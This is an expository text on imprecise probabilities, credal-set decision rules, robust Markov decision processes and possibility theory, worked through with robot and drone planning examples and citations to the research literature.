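A robot's speed and travel time, like the cube's side and volume, cannot both have a uniform prior. Suppose the robot must travel 100 metres at somewhere between 1 and 2 metres per second. With a uniform prior over speed, the probability that it is slower than 1.5 metres per second is 1/2. Its travel time is between 50 and 100 seconds, and at 1.5 metres per second the trip takes 66.7 seconds. With a uniform prior over time, the probability that the trip takes longer than that is $(100-66.7)/50$, or 2/3.

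The difference can change what a planner does. Suppose a delivery gives a reward of 1 if the robot arrives within 66.7 seconds, and another job gives a certain reward of 0.4. The delivery's expected reward is 0.5 under the first prior and 0.33 under the second, so the planner should choose the delivery under the first prior and the other job under the second.

The philosopher Jake Chandler generalised this kind of example in an argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that someone who suspends judgement about a quantity should treat equal intervals of its values alike, and should also suspend judgement about any other quantity that describes the same thing. No single distribution over the robot's speed meets both requirements, because it would have to be uniform over both speed and time. The set of all distributions over speed meets them, because it is also the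 set of all distributions over time.

Some Bayesians defend a maximally noncommittal prior, the one with the greatest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, so this prior depends on which quantity the modeller spreads the distribution over. Jon Williamson accepts this and argues that the choice of language is itself evidence. An engineer might describe a robot by its speed because that is what its motor controls. Williamson's argument is plausible for a robot but less so for Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say which list of possible next objects would be the natural one.

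Followers of de Finetti reply more simply that a prior only has to be consistent with the evidence, not neutral, and both priors over the robot's speed are consistent with it. This answers Chandler, but they thereby concede that the planner's choice between the two jobs depends on something other than its evidence. That matters less if the planner can test the robot first, since one timed run would make both priors irrelevant.

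### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one marble, and each of these four bets pays the same prize.

| The bet wins on | Probability of winning | Range over the possible urns |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $r$ | 1/3 |
| Black | $b$ | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $r+y$ | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $b+y$ | 2/3 |

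Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". For an expected-utility maximiser, the first preference implies $r>b$ and the second implies $b+y>r+y$, which simplifies to $b>r$. No distribution satisfies both inequalities, whatever the prize is worth. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets now also win on yellow.

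An agent that judges each bet by the lowest probability in its range makes these choices, because 1/3 is greater than 0 in the first and 2/3 is greater than 1/3 in the second. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, insisted that such behaviour is "deliberate and orderly" and that many reasonable people do not want to change it.

The popularity of Ellsberg's choices is weak evidence that they are rational. Some experiments have found the pattern less often than researchers usually assume, and Hill notes that people tend to prefer the unknown urn when they bet on one of ten possible colours. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people carry over a sensible habit from ordinary life, where someone offering a bet may know something about it or be able to influence the odds. A precise probability model that allows for cheating can produce the same choices.

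A Bayesian can also object without questioning anyone's psychology. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two choices the agent will face. An agent with the common preferences bets on red after heads and on "black or yellow" after tails. Exactly one of those bets wins whatever colour is drawn, so the agent's chance of winning is 1/2. An agent with the opposite preferences bets on black after heads and on "red or yellow" after tails, and its chance is also 1/2 for every colour. The two plans are equally good before the toss, yet the first agent strictly prefers its own bet after either result. A defender of Ellsberg's choices can say that the coin balanced one unknown against another and no longer does so once it lands. That answer is coherent, but it means the agent's preferences between plans can change simply because time has passed.

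Even if the choices are rational, they do not show that an agent needs a set of probabilities. Hill describes a rule that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, which uses a single distribution over models. The agent calculates a bet's expected utility under each model, applies a curved function that gives low values more weight, and then averages the results using that distribution. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to an urn with no black marbles and one with no yellow marbles, and the function is the square root. A bet on red then scores 0.58 and one on black 0.41, while "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.79, which matches the common choices. Ellsberg's example is therefore evidence against maximising expected utility, but an agent can reject that rule and still use one distribution over models.

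### The weight of evidence

John Maynard Keynes observed in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always gives it a more substantial basis, which he called the weight of the evidence. A probability of 1/2 that a coin will land heads has great weight after a thousand tosses split evenly between heads and tails, and almost none before the first toss. Bayesians point out that an agent with little evidence will change its mind faster, as in the example of the two-armed gambling machine. Supporters of sets say the agent's present beliefs should reflect the difference, with a range of 0 to 1 for the untested coin and a single value for the well-tested one.

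A distribution over chances sometimes represents an agent's evidence better than a set of probabilities does. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin imagined a spectator at three tennis matches. In the first, the spectator knows that the players are equally good. In the second, the spectator has never heard of either player. In the third, the spectator knows that one player is far better but not which one. The probability that the player serving first will win is 1/2 in every case. A distribution over that player's true chance of winning distinguishes all three matches. It peaks at 1/2 for the first, is widely spread for the second, and peaks near 0 and 1 for the third. A convex credal set runs from near 0 to near 1 for both the second and the third, so it barely distinguishes them.

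The width of the range also does not measure the amount of evidence. If two reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the agent has plenty of evidence but still a wide range.

The stronger argument from weight concerns choice. As Hill complains, a Bayesian with only one decision left treats the tested and untested coins alike, whereas a set of probabilities allows the agent to treat them differently. Hill proposes giving the agent a nested family of sets and having it use a wider one when more is at stake. A warehouse robot might use a probability range of 0.45 to 0.55 to choose a route for an empty trolley and 0.3 to 0.7 when it is carrying glass. Weight would then have a clear role in decisions, although someone would still have to decide how cautious the robot should be with each load.

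### Choosing with a set

Suppose an agent must choose between 0.4 for certain and a gamble that pays 1 or nothing, and it knows only that the probability of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7. The gamble has a higher expected value than the sure payment if that probability is above 0.4, and a lower one if it is below. Expected value alone therefore doesn't settle the choice, and the agent needs another rule.

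Under maximin expected utility, the agent chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected value. The gamble's lowest expected value is 0.3, so the agent takes the sure 0.4. An agent that considered only the best case would take the gamble. Hurwicz's rule, which uses a weighted average of the two cases, also favours the gamble if the worst case gets less than three quarters of the weight.

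Three other rules remove options but don't choose among those that remain. With interval dominance, the agent rejects an option if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. With maximality, it rejects an option if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. With E-admissibility, which Levi favoured, it keeps only the options that are best under at least one distribution. Under all three rules, the agent may choose either the gamble or the sure 0.4.

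These rules can disagree when there are more options. Suppose we add a second gamble that pays 1 exactly when the first pays nothing, so its probability of paying is also between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Rule | Gamble or sure 0.4 | With the opposite gamble added |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | Sure 0.4 | Sure 0.4 |
| Interval dominance | Both remain | All three remain |
| Maximality | Both remain | All three remain |
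| E-admissibility | Both remain | Only the two gambles remain |

Under any distribution, at least one of the gambles has a chance of winning of 0.5 or more, so the sure 0.4 is never the best option. An agent using E-admissibility therefore rejects it. Maximality permits it because neither gamble beats it under every distribution, and maximin selects it. But if the agent can toss a fair coin to pick one of the gambles, it has a 0.5 chance of winning whatever the true probability is, so an agent using maximin or maximality should also reject the sure 0.4.

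Interval dominance is the most permissive of the rules. Suppose another gamble pays 0.9 when the first pays 1, and 0.02 otherwise. Its expected value is between 0.28 and 0.64, and it is worse than the first gamble under every distribution in the set. An agent using maximality rejects it, but an agent using interval dominance keeps it because it compares only the two gambles' ranges of expected value, which overlap.

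Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several of these rules on six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. A planner that picks one probability from that range could choose any of three bets, depending on the value it picks, and Troffaes takes this as a reason not to pick a single probability. Maximality leaves four bets. Maximin selects a guaranteed 2.35, although at every probability in the range some other bet has a higher expected value. Which bet that is depends on the probability.

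Maximin can also be extremely cautious. If the agent knows nothing about an urn and uses the full range from 0 to 1 for the probability of drawing black, it would rather bet on black from an urn known to have one black ball in a hundred than from the unknown urn. Hill replies that a set of beliefs need not include everything the evidence permits, so the agent could use 0.4 to 0.6. But then an observer can't tell whether the set is narrower because the agent believes more or because it minds uncertainty less. An older form of maximin, which ignores probabilities and looks only at the worst outcome, is more cautious still. It would value a gamble at 0 even if the agent knew it paid off at least 99 times in 100. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, object that using this form when some probabilities are known means willingly ignoring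 information.

The more permissive rules avoid this caution, but a robot still has to act when two options remain. Its designers could have it wait, follow a default, choose at random, or pick a distribution from the set. If it always acts on the same distribution, it behaves like a Bayesian. If it picks a new one for each decision, it may turn down two bets in a row that together guarantee a profit, as Elga pointed out. Supporters of sets regard the indecision as appropriate when evidence is poor. That seems right as a description of belief, but the designers still have to make a choice that a Bayesian planner would have made for them.

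### Learning from total ignorance

An agent that starts with every possible probability for an obstacle, from 0 to 1, cannot learn from its sensor, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Three alarms in a row multiply the odds of an obstacle by 64, but a probability that started at 0.00016 rises only to about 0.01. After six alarms, a probability that started at 0.0000025 is also at about 0.01. However many alarms the robot receives, some probability in the set started low enough to still be near 0, so the range stays at 0 to 1.

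Walley accepted the result and concluded that total ignorance is a poor starting point for practical work. An agent can learn if its starting set is only close to total ignorance. If the robot starts with a range of 0.01 to 0.99, three alarms raise the lower end to 0.39 and six raise it to 0.98.

In 1996 Walley proposed a standard set of this sort, the imprecise Dirichlet model, for predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag whose contents are unknown. For two colours, it consists of all the Beta distributions $\text{Beta}(st, s(1-t))$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. The number $s$ is the same for all of them and works like a number of imaginary earlier draws, while $t$ is the share of those draws that were red. (Dirichlet distributions extend this to more colours.) Before any real draws, the probability of red can be anything from 0 to 1. After $n$ draws, of which $a$ were red, the range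 is

$$\frac{a}{n+s} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{a+s}{n+s}$$

Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, uses Walley's example of six draws: blue, green, blue, blue, green, red. With $s=2$, the probability that the next marble is red is between 0.125 and 0.375. With $s=1$, it is between 0.143 and 0.286. If 60 draws gave the same proportions, the range with $s=2$ would be 0.161 to 0.194. The width of the range is $s/(n+s)$, so it falls from 1 to 1/2 over the first $s$ draws.

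The range doesn't depend on how many colours the agent thinks there might be, which is an advantage for an agent that doesn't know what it may encounter. With a uniform prior, the probability of red after the same six draws is 0.25 if the categories are "red" and "other", 0.22 if they are red, blue and green, and 0.125 if there are ten colours. Some Bayesian priors are less sensitive to the number of categories. For example, one that Wilfred Perks proposed in 1947 gives 0.21 with two categories and 0.16 with ten.

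The agent can learn because every distribution in the set gives its initial estimate no more weight than $s$ draws. That limit is already a belief about the bag. With $s=2$, and with each marble put back after it is drawn, the model gives a probability of at most 1/3 that exactly one of the first two marbles will be red. For a bag known to be half red, it would be 1/2. So the set leaves the probability that the next marble is red completely open, but it restricts the probabilities for the next two marbles taken together. Bernard suggests an $s$ of 1 or 2. As $s$ approaches 0, a single red marble is enough to convince the agent that every marble is red, and as $s$ grows without limit, the agent never learns anything. A Bayesian can fairly ask why choosing $s$ is any less arbitrary than choosing a prior.

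A more serious problem for robots is that the model assumes the agent sees each marble correctly. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, proved that if any colour could be mistaken for any other, however rarely, the range stays at 0 to 1 no matter how many marbles the agent sees. With two colours and $s=2$, two red marbles seen perfectly give a range of 0.5 to 1. With even a one-in-a-million chance of misreading a marble, the range is 0 to 1, because the set always includes a distribution that starts out close enough to certain that the bag contains no red marbles for both sightings to count as mistakes. The same happens if the agent predicts its next reading instead of the true colour.

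In one of their examples, the observer is right 80 per cent of the time, like the obstacle sensor, and reports one colour 12 times and the other 23 times. Almost every distribution in the set gives the first colour a probability of about 0.34, and the upper end of the range reaches 1 only because of distributions with $t$ above 0.99999. A designer could restore learning by excluding the most extreme values of $t$, and an agent with noisy sensors can't learn without such a cutoff, but the evidence doesn't determine where to put it.

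## Planning against a set of possible models

Engineers in robust control and formal verification (mathematically proving that systems behave as intended) also plan with sets of models. They do so more to guarantee how well an agent will perform than to describe what it believes, which was Levi's and Walley's concern. A proof that a drone will reach its landing pad with probability 0.9 is of little use if it holds only for one guessed value of the drone's mass. The engineers therefore keep every model that fits what they know and choose the policy with the best guaranteed result. This is maximin expected utility, applied to a whole policy instead of a single bet.

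Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that a policy performs at least as well as guaranteed whenever the true model is in the set of possible models. If the set has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true model, the guarantee holds with at least that probability.

### The robust Bellman equation

A robust MDP has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP, but a set $\mathcal{T}$ of possible transition functions instead of just one. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain it as a game. The agent picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent, which researchers usually call nature, picks the transition function in the set that is worst for that policy. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected return in this worst case:

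$$\max_\pi \min_{T\in\mathcal{T}} \mathbb{E}^{T}_{\pi}[G]$$

In the most widely used version, each state $s$ and action $a$ has its own set $\mathcal{T}_{s,a}$ of distributions over next states, and the opponent chooses from each of these sets separately. The Bellman equation then becomes

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big(R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{T}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big)$$

The agent still maximises over actions. For each action, the new inner minimum is the lowest expected value given by any distribution in the set. As before, a computer can solve the equation by applying it repeatedly.

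Suppose the robot in the four-cell corridor knows only that its moves succeed with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. The worst case for every intended move is a success probability of 0.8. In that case, the value of cell 1 falls from 0.87 to 0.83, cell 2 from 0.98 to 0.95, and cell 4 from 0.99 to 0.98, but the best policy stays the same.

### Intervals step by step

The worst case is slightly harder to compute when each next state has its own probability interval. Badings and colleagues give an example of an action that leads to one state with probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose these states are worth 10 and 0, and ignore rewards and discounting.

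The opponent first gives each state its lower bound, 0.5 and 0.2. These add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to assign. The opponent then gives the state worth 0 as much as its upper bound allows, which is another 0.2. The remaining 0.1 goes to the better state.

| Value of next state | Interval | Lower bound | Spare probability received | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
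| 10 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The guaranteed value is therefore $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The better state's probability can't fall to its lower bound of 0.5, because the other state would then need a probability of 0.5, which is above its upper bound. In the best case, the spare probability goes to the better state first, which raises its probability to 0.8 and gives a value of 8. To find the guaranteed value with more than two next states, the computer sorts them from worst to best and assigns the spare probability in that order until none is left. This calculation is fast, which is one reason interval MDPs are popular.

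Other planners put a margin of error around the whole distribution. If the estimated probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and the errors can total at most 0.2, the opponent can move 0.1 of probability from the better state to the worse one, which again gives a value of 6.

As with Wald's theorem, the robust planner behaves like a pessimistic Bayesian who believes the probability is 0.6. Grand-Clément proves a version of this for whole policies, showing that if the set is convex and the opponent can choose separately at each state, the best robust policy is also optimal for one model in the set. The pessimistic model again changes with the task. If the two states swap values, their worst-case probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the guaranteed value is 2. An engineer who wants to reuse a model for several tasks therefore has a reason to keep the whole set.

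### Rectangularity and its price

The opponent's freedom to choose separately in each state is called rectangularity, because the set of models is then a product of smaller sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. The assumption is often false. A drone's mass may be unknown, for example, but it is the same everywhere the drone flies.

Suppose a robot drifts left at every fork with the same unknown probability $p$, between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise drifts right. To reach its goal it must go left at the first fork and right at the second, so it succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$. This is lowest at either end of the range, where it is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. A planner that assumes rectangularity lets $p$ differ between forks, so its worst case is $p=0.2$ at the first and $p=0.8$ at the second. The guaranteed probability of success then falls to $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$.

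The lower figure is still a valid guarantee, because the rectangular set contains every model in the original set. But it can lead to a worse choice. If another route succeeds with probability 0.1, the rectangular planner will take it, although the route with the forks guarantees 0.16. The assumption matters when the worst value of $p$ at one state is a good value at another. If the robot needs to go left at both forks, $p=0.2$ is the worst value at both, and the answer is 0.04 with or without the assumption.

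The benefit of rectangularity is faster planning. Grand-Clément explains why from the opponent's side. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the opponent also faces an MDP, where the actions are the available distributions and the rewards are the negative of the agent's. An ordinary MDP is easy to solve partly because choosing an action in one state does not restrict the choice in another. Rectangularity lets the opponent choose distributions independently in the same way, so the usual MDP methods can find the worst case.

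Rectangularity also makes one policy best from every starting state. Grand-Clément shows that without it, the best policy for an agent that might start in either of two states can differ from the best policy for an agent that knows which one it is in. An agent might therefore not want to follow its original plan once it learns its state.

A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, lets the unknown probabilities for different actions at the same state depend on each other, but not those at different states. In an example equivalent to one from Suilen and colleagues, action $a$ leads to a result worth 50 with probability $p$ and 100 otherwise, while action $b$ leads to a result worth 100 with probability $p$ and 50 otherwise. The value of $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. An opponent that sees the action first will set $p$ to 0.9 against $a$ and 0.1 against $b$, so the agent can expect only 55. If the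 opponent has to choose $p$ without seeing the action, the agent can toss a fair coin between $a$ and $b$ and expect 75 whatever $p$ is.

The usual convention for s-rectangular sets is that the opponent doesn't see the action, so the best policy may randomise. The required probabilities can be irrational. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and rewards of 0 and 1, the best policy chooses an action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, or about 0.73.

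### How hard the problem is

Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 how these assumptions affect the computation. The table gives their results for convex sets, as summarized by Suilen and colleagues. These results apply to discounted returns when one unknown model holds throughout.

| What the opponent can choose separately | Kind of policy the agent needs | Finding a given policy's worst case |
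|---|---|---|
| Each state and action | Deterministic, no memory | Polynomial time |
| Each state | Randomised, no memory | Polynomial time |
| Nothing | Randomised, with memory | NP-hard |

If the set of models is not convex, finding the worst case can be NP-hard even if the set is rectangular. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

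Grand-Clément presents a proof of the hardness result by Joel Goh and coauthors, in which the agent has no choices. A traveller moves at random between $n$ towns along one-way roads and earns 1 on every visit to the home town. The opponent sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must those on the roads into it. Because of this second condition, the opponent can't set the probabilities for each town independently, so the set is not rectangular.

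The opponent wants to make visits home as rare as possible. Its two conditions imply that the average time between visits is at most $n$ steps, so the traveller's return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The opponent can reduce the return to exactly this bound only if some round trip visits every town once. Deciding whether a road network contains such a trip is NP-hard, so finding the worst case is NP-hard too.

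Researchers have looked for assumptions weaker than rectangularity. One candidate, r-rectangularity, treats every transition as a known mixture of a few unknown distributions that the whole model shares. Dynamic programming is the method of solving Bellman-type equations. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it works for every choice of rewards only if the set is rectangular in one of the two senses in the table. If rewards do not depend on the next state, it also works for some other sets, including r-rectangular ones, but for each of these some rectangular set gives every policy the same guarantee.

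Weakening the assumption in this way therefore doesn't make the planner less cautious. To get 0.16 for the robot at the forks, an engineer has to give up dynamic programming. With a single unknown number this matters little, because a computer can try many values of $p$. But each further unknown multiplies the number of combinations, so for larger problems engineers have to approximate or exploit some special structure.

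Even the rectangular case is not fully settled. Earlier polynomial-time results were often for approximate answers, with the precision and discount factor fixed. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies exact answers for sets defined by linear inequalities, which include intervals. If the opponent chooses separately for each state and action, an algorithm can find the worst case of a memoryless policy in polynomial time. Deciding whether any policy guarantees a given value is in NP, meaning that a proposed policy can be checked quickly, though finding one may be slow. For s-rectangular sets, Pérez shows only that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide this, which could still take exponential time.

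A polynomial-time method for this decision would also solve parity games, a family of two-player games on graphs, in polynomial time. Whether parity games can be solved that quickly is, according to Pérez, a long-standing open question. The difficulty is smaller in practice. Pérez shows that, for a fixed discount factor, robust policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, runs in polynomial time when the opponent chooses separately for each state and action.

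### Fixed and changing models

The opponent may have to choose one model at the start and keep it (static uncertainty), or it may be free to choose again at every step (dynamic uncertainty). For example, a drone's mass stays the same during a flight, while the wind can change from one second to the next.

An example from Grand-Clément shows what an agent can gain from memory if the model is fixed. A robot repeatedly chooses between two doors without knowing which is which. One leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, and either way the robot then returns to the start. Without memory, the best it can do is choose at random every time, which guarantees a return of 2.37 with a discount factor of 0.9. If it remembers the result of its first random choice, it can go to the good room on every later trip, which raises its guaranteed return to 4.29.

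If the opponent can swap the doors between trips, the robot can't use the first result to predict the next one, and the guarantee falls back to 2.37. The same happens with fixed doors if the engineer makes the set convex by adding every mixture of the two layouts. The opponent can then choose a model in which each door leads to the good room half the time, so the robot has nothing useful to learn. Levi's requirement that belief be represented by a convex set can therefore reduce an agent's guaranteed return by almost half.

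Garud Iyengar proved in 2005 that static and dynamic uncertainty give the same guaranteed value when the agent sees the state and the opponent chooses separately for each state and action. The best policy then needs no memory, so the opponent faces the same situation every time the agent returns to a state and gains nothing by changing its choice.

This is convenient for computation, since the engineer doesn't have to decide which kind of uncertainty is present. But it means that the robust planner assigns no value to learning. Suppose one arm of a gambling machine pays with a known probability of 0.55 and the other with an unknown probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The robust planner evaluates the unknown arm at 0.3 and never tries it, even if it has a thousand pulls. A Bayesian planner with a uniform prior over that range would try the arm to learn more about it. Engineers can narrow the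 intervals as data come in and then plan again, but the robust Bellman equation gives the agent no reason to collect those data.

### Finite sets of models

Intervals work badly when an engineer is unsure whether a transition is possible at all. Suppose a robot has two maps of a building, one with the left door open and the right door locked, and the other with the reverse. If the engineer gives each door its own interval from 0 to 1 for the probability that it is open, the opponent can lock both doors and the guaranteed value is 0. Standard algorithms also tend to assume that every model in the set allows the same transitions, so they usually require intervals with a lower bound above 0.

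A multiple-environment MDP avoids this by using a finite list of complete models, which may have different transition graphs. With the two maps, the robot can try one door and, if it is locked, go to the other, which requires it to remember the first attempt. If getting through gives a reward of 1 and a failed attempt takes one step, the guaranteed return is 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9. Choosing the first door by coin toss raises the guaranteed expected return to 0.95.

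A Bayesian would treat the correct map as the hidden state of a POMDP and start with a probability for each map. With equal probabilities, the expected return is also 0.95, and no other probabilities make it lower. The robust planner's return therefore equals the Bayesian's expected return under the least favourable prior, in line with Wald's theorem.

Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, apply the same idea to agents that also have unreliable sensors. The set of models may come, for example, from several experts who disagree about how to model a problem. They show that planning against a finite list of POMDPs is a special case of planning in one POMDP with a set of possible initial beliefs, and they give exact and approximate algorithms for it. This brings the method very close to using a credal set over models. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon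 Objectives* (2026) motivates the approach with cases in which several models are plausible "without a defensible probability distribution over them", such as a robot with one of several possible actuators.

Keeping the list finite also makes some questions easier than they are for general POMDPs. Suilen and colleagues report that deciding whether an agent can reach a goal with probability 1 takes at most polynomial memory for a multiple-environment MDP, but can take exponential time for a POMDP. For more complicated goals, such as returning to a charging station infinitely often while visiting a dangerous area only finitely often, the question can be undecidable for POMDPs but remains decidable for a finite list of MDPs. The list is easier to handle because the true MDP never changes, whereas a hidden location can change as the agent moves.

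### When the agent cannot see the state

A robust POMDP combines a set of models with unreliable observation. Iyengar's result no longer holds, so the engineer must specify when the opponent has to commit to a choice. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) call this stickiness in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* and illustrate it with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, so the opponent's choice is fixed from the start. Wind keeps changing, so the choice is never fixed. A town still trying out positions for its drone monitors is an intermediate case, because the probability of detection becomes fixed only once the monitors are in place.

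In a small example, Bovy and colleagues calculate a value of 66⅔ when the unknown probabilities are fixed and 65½ when they can change. An agent that can't see the state relies on memory, so it may behave differently on two visits to the same state. An opponent that can change the probabilities between visits can exploit this. The difference is small here, but it means that two correct algorithms can give different answers to what looks like the same problem. Bovy and colleagues found that earlier algorithms for robust POMDPs differed in whether they let the probabilities change, and that this assumption was often unstated.

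The order of moves can matter much more. In another of their examples, the value is 150 if the opponent must choose before seeing the agent's action and only 30 if it chooses afterwards. The larger value seems more appropriate for most physical unknowns, since they don't respond to the agent's action; the wind, for example, doesn't change because a drone turns. The smaller value suits a real adversary who can observe the agent's action and respond to it.

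Bovy and colleagues translate robust POMDPs into partially observable stochastic games, in which two players with limited information compete. They use this to prove that a best policy always exists when the number of steps is finite. When they wrote, it was still an open question whether one always exists for discounted returns over an unlimited number of steps. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) shows that the translation also works in reverse for goals such as reaching a target or avoiding a danger forever, if the sets of possible models are rectangular and have finitely many corners. Results about the games therefore also apply to robust POMDPs with these goals and sets.

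If the agent sees the state, a computer can decide in linear time whether some policy is certain to keep it out of danger, but this can take exponential time if it doesn't. When the agent doesn't see the state, it is also undecidable whether some policy can reach a target with at least a given probability. This question is already undecidable for ordinary POMDPs, so robustness isn't the cause.

### A drone of unknown mass

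A real drone has a continuous position and velocity, not a short list of states. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, turn such a system into an interval MDP. Their drone moves along a line and has a mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. The same force changes a lighter drone's speed more, and random disturbances such as wind also affect the motion. They model these disturbances with probabilities and the mass as a range, like the car's mass in the earlier example.

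They first divide the possible combinations of position and velocity into small regions, each of which becomes a state. Each action aims for one region, with the force calculated as if the mass were exactly 1 kg. To find the transition probabilities, they take many samples of the random disturbance. For each sample, they draw a box around all the positions and velocities the drone might end up with across the range of possible masses.

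Suppose there are 100 samples. If 60 of the boxes lie entirely inside a region, the drone lands there in those 60 cases whatever its mass. If another 15 boxes overlap the region's edge, the drone may or may not land there in those cases. The transition probability is roughly between 0.60 and 0.75, and Badings and colleagues widen this interval to allow for sampling error. A larger range of masses makes the boxes bigger and the interval wider. Badings and colleagues then solve the interval MDP and convert its policy back into forces for the real drone. At a confidence level the user chooses in advance, the drone's probability of success is at least the calculated value for every mass in the range.

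In their test, the drone had to reach a given position within 12 steps without going too fast. They used 480 regions and 20,000 samples, and the computation took about three seconds. For comparison, they built a second controller that assumed a mass of exactly 1 kg. When the real mass was at either end of the range, the second controller's success probability was lower than guaranteed from 6 per cent of the starting states. The robust controller met its guarantee from all of them.

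It also met its guarantees for masses well outside the range, which suggests that the guarantees were lower than they needed to be. Badings and colleagues made the random disturbance almost zero in this test to isolate the effect of the mass. They did not compare their method with a planner that had a probability distribution over the mass. The result is therefore good evidence that a planner should account for an unknown mass, which a Bayesian planner would also do.

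The method needs more computation as variables are added, because each one multiplies the number of regions. Badings and colleagues also tried to keep five rooms of a building within 2.5 degrees of 21 °C, using radiators whose power was uncertain by 10 per cent. The ten temperatures, one for each room and each radiator, were too many to divide into regions directly, so they planned for each room separately and treated heat from neighbouring rooms as another unknown within fixed limits. That made the problem small enough to solve, but each room's controller had to allow for neighbours up to 5 degrees warmer or colder, even in combinations that would never occur in the real building.

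## Possibility theory as a replacement for probability

Engineers who say that a move succeeds with probability between 0.8 and 0.95 still need some basis for both limits. Sometimes they know only that success is more plausible than a slip, and a slip more plausible than a breakdown. Sabbadin, Fargier and Lang (1998), in *Towards qualitative approaches to multi-stage decision making*, observe that knowledge in AI often provides only this kind of ordering, both of outcomes and of preferences. They build on possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh proposed in 1978 and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed. In their view, an agent that knows only an ordering should plan with it rather than invent numbers.

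*Qualitative Possibilistic Mixed-Observable MDPs* (Drougard, Farges and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a robot that enters a room for the first time and has to find the exit. The exit is almost certainly in a wall, but it could be a staircase in the middle of the floor. A Bayesian robot must give the staircase some small probability, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Nobody has the data to choose between one in a thousand and one in a million, yet the choice can greatly change what the robot does.

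### Possibility and necessity

A possibility distribution $\pi$ gives each outcome a grade between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully possible), and at least one outcome must have grade 1. The possibility of an event $A$ is the grade of its most possible outcome. Its necessity is 1 minus the possibility that it fails to happen:

$$\Pi(A)=\max_{x\in A}\pi(x), \qquad N(A)=1-\Pi(\text{not } A)$$

Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez (2011), in *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, explain possibility as how consistent an event is with what the agent knows, and necessity as how strongly that knowledge implies the event. If the robot gives "exit in a wall" grade 1 and "staircase" grade 0.2, the wall has possibility 1 and necessity 0.8, while the staircase has possibility 0.2 and necessity 0.

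An agent that knows nothing gives every outcome grade 1. Every event that might happen then has possibility 1, and every event that might not happen has necessity 0. This avoids the problem with the cube, because an agent that gives grade 1 to every side length also gives grade 1 to every volume.

Heads and tails both correctly get a possibility grade of 1 for a coin of unknown bias. They get the same grades for a coin known to be fair, because both sides of that coin are also fully possible. The grades therefore omit the agent's knowledge that the second coin is fair, whereas a single probability of 1/2 omits its ignorance of the first coin's bias.

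In this version of the theory, only the order of the grades matters. The numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.2 could just as well be the words "normal", "unusual" and "rare", and subtracting from 1 only reverses the scale. Adding or multiplying the grades would be meaningless, so every calculation has to use maximum and minimum.

### Rating an action

Dubois and Prade rate an action by combining the possibility $\pi(x)$ of each outcome with its utility $u(x)$, which also runs from 0 to 1. They have an optimistic criterion and a pessimistic one:

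$$U_{\text{opt}}=\max_x \min(\pi(x),u(x)), \qquad U_{\text{pes}}=\min_x \max(1-\pi(x),u(x))$$

Suppose an action has a good outcome with possibility 1 and utility 1, and a bad one with possibility 0.4 and utility 0.2.

| Outcome | Possibility | Utility | Smaller of possibility and utility | Larger of 1 − possibility and utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

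The optimistic value is the largest number in the fourth column, 1. The pessimistic value is the smallest number in the last column, 0.6.

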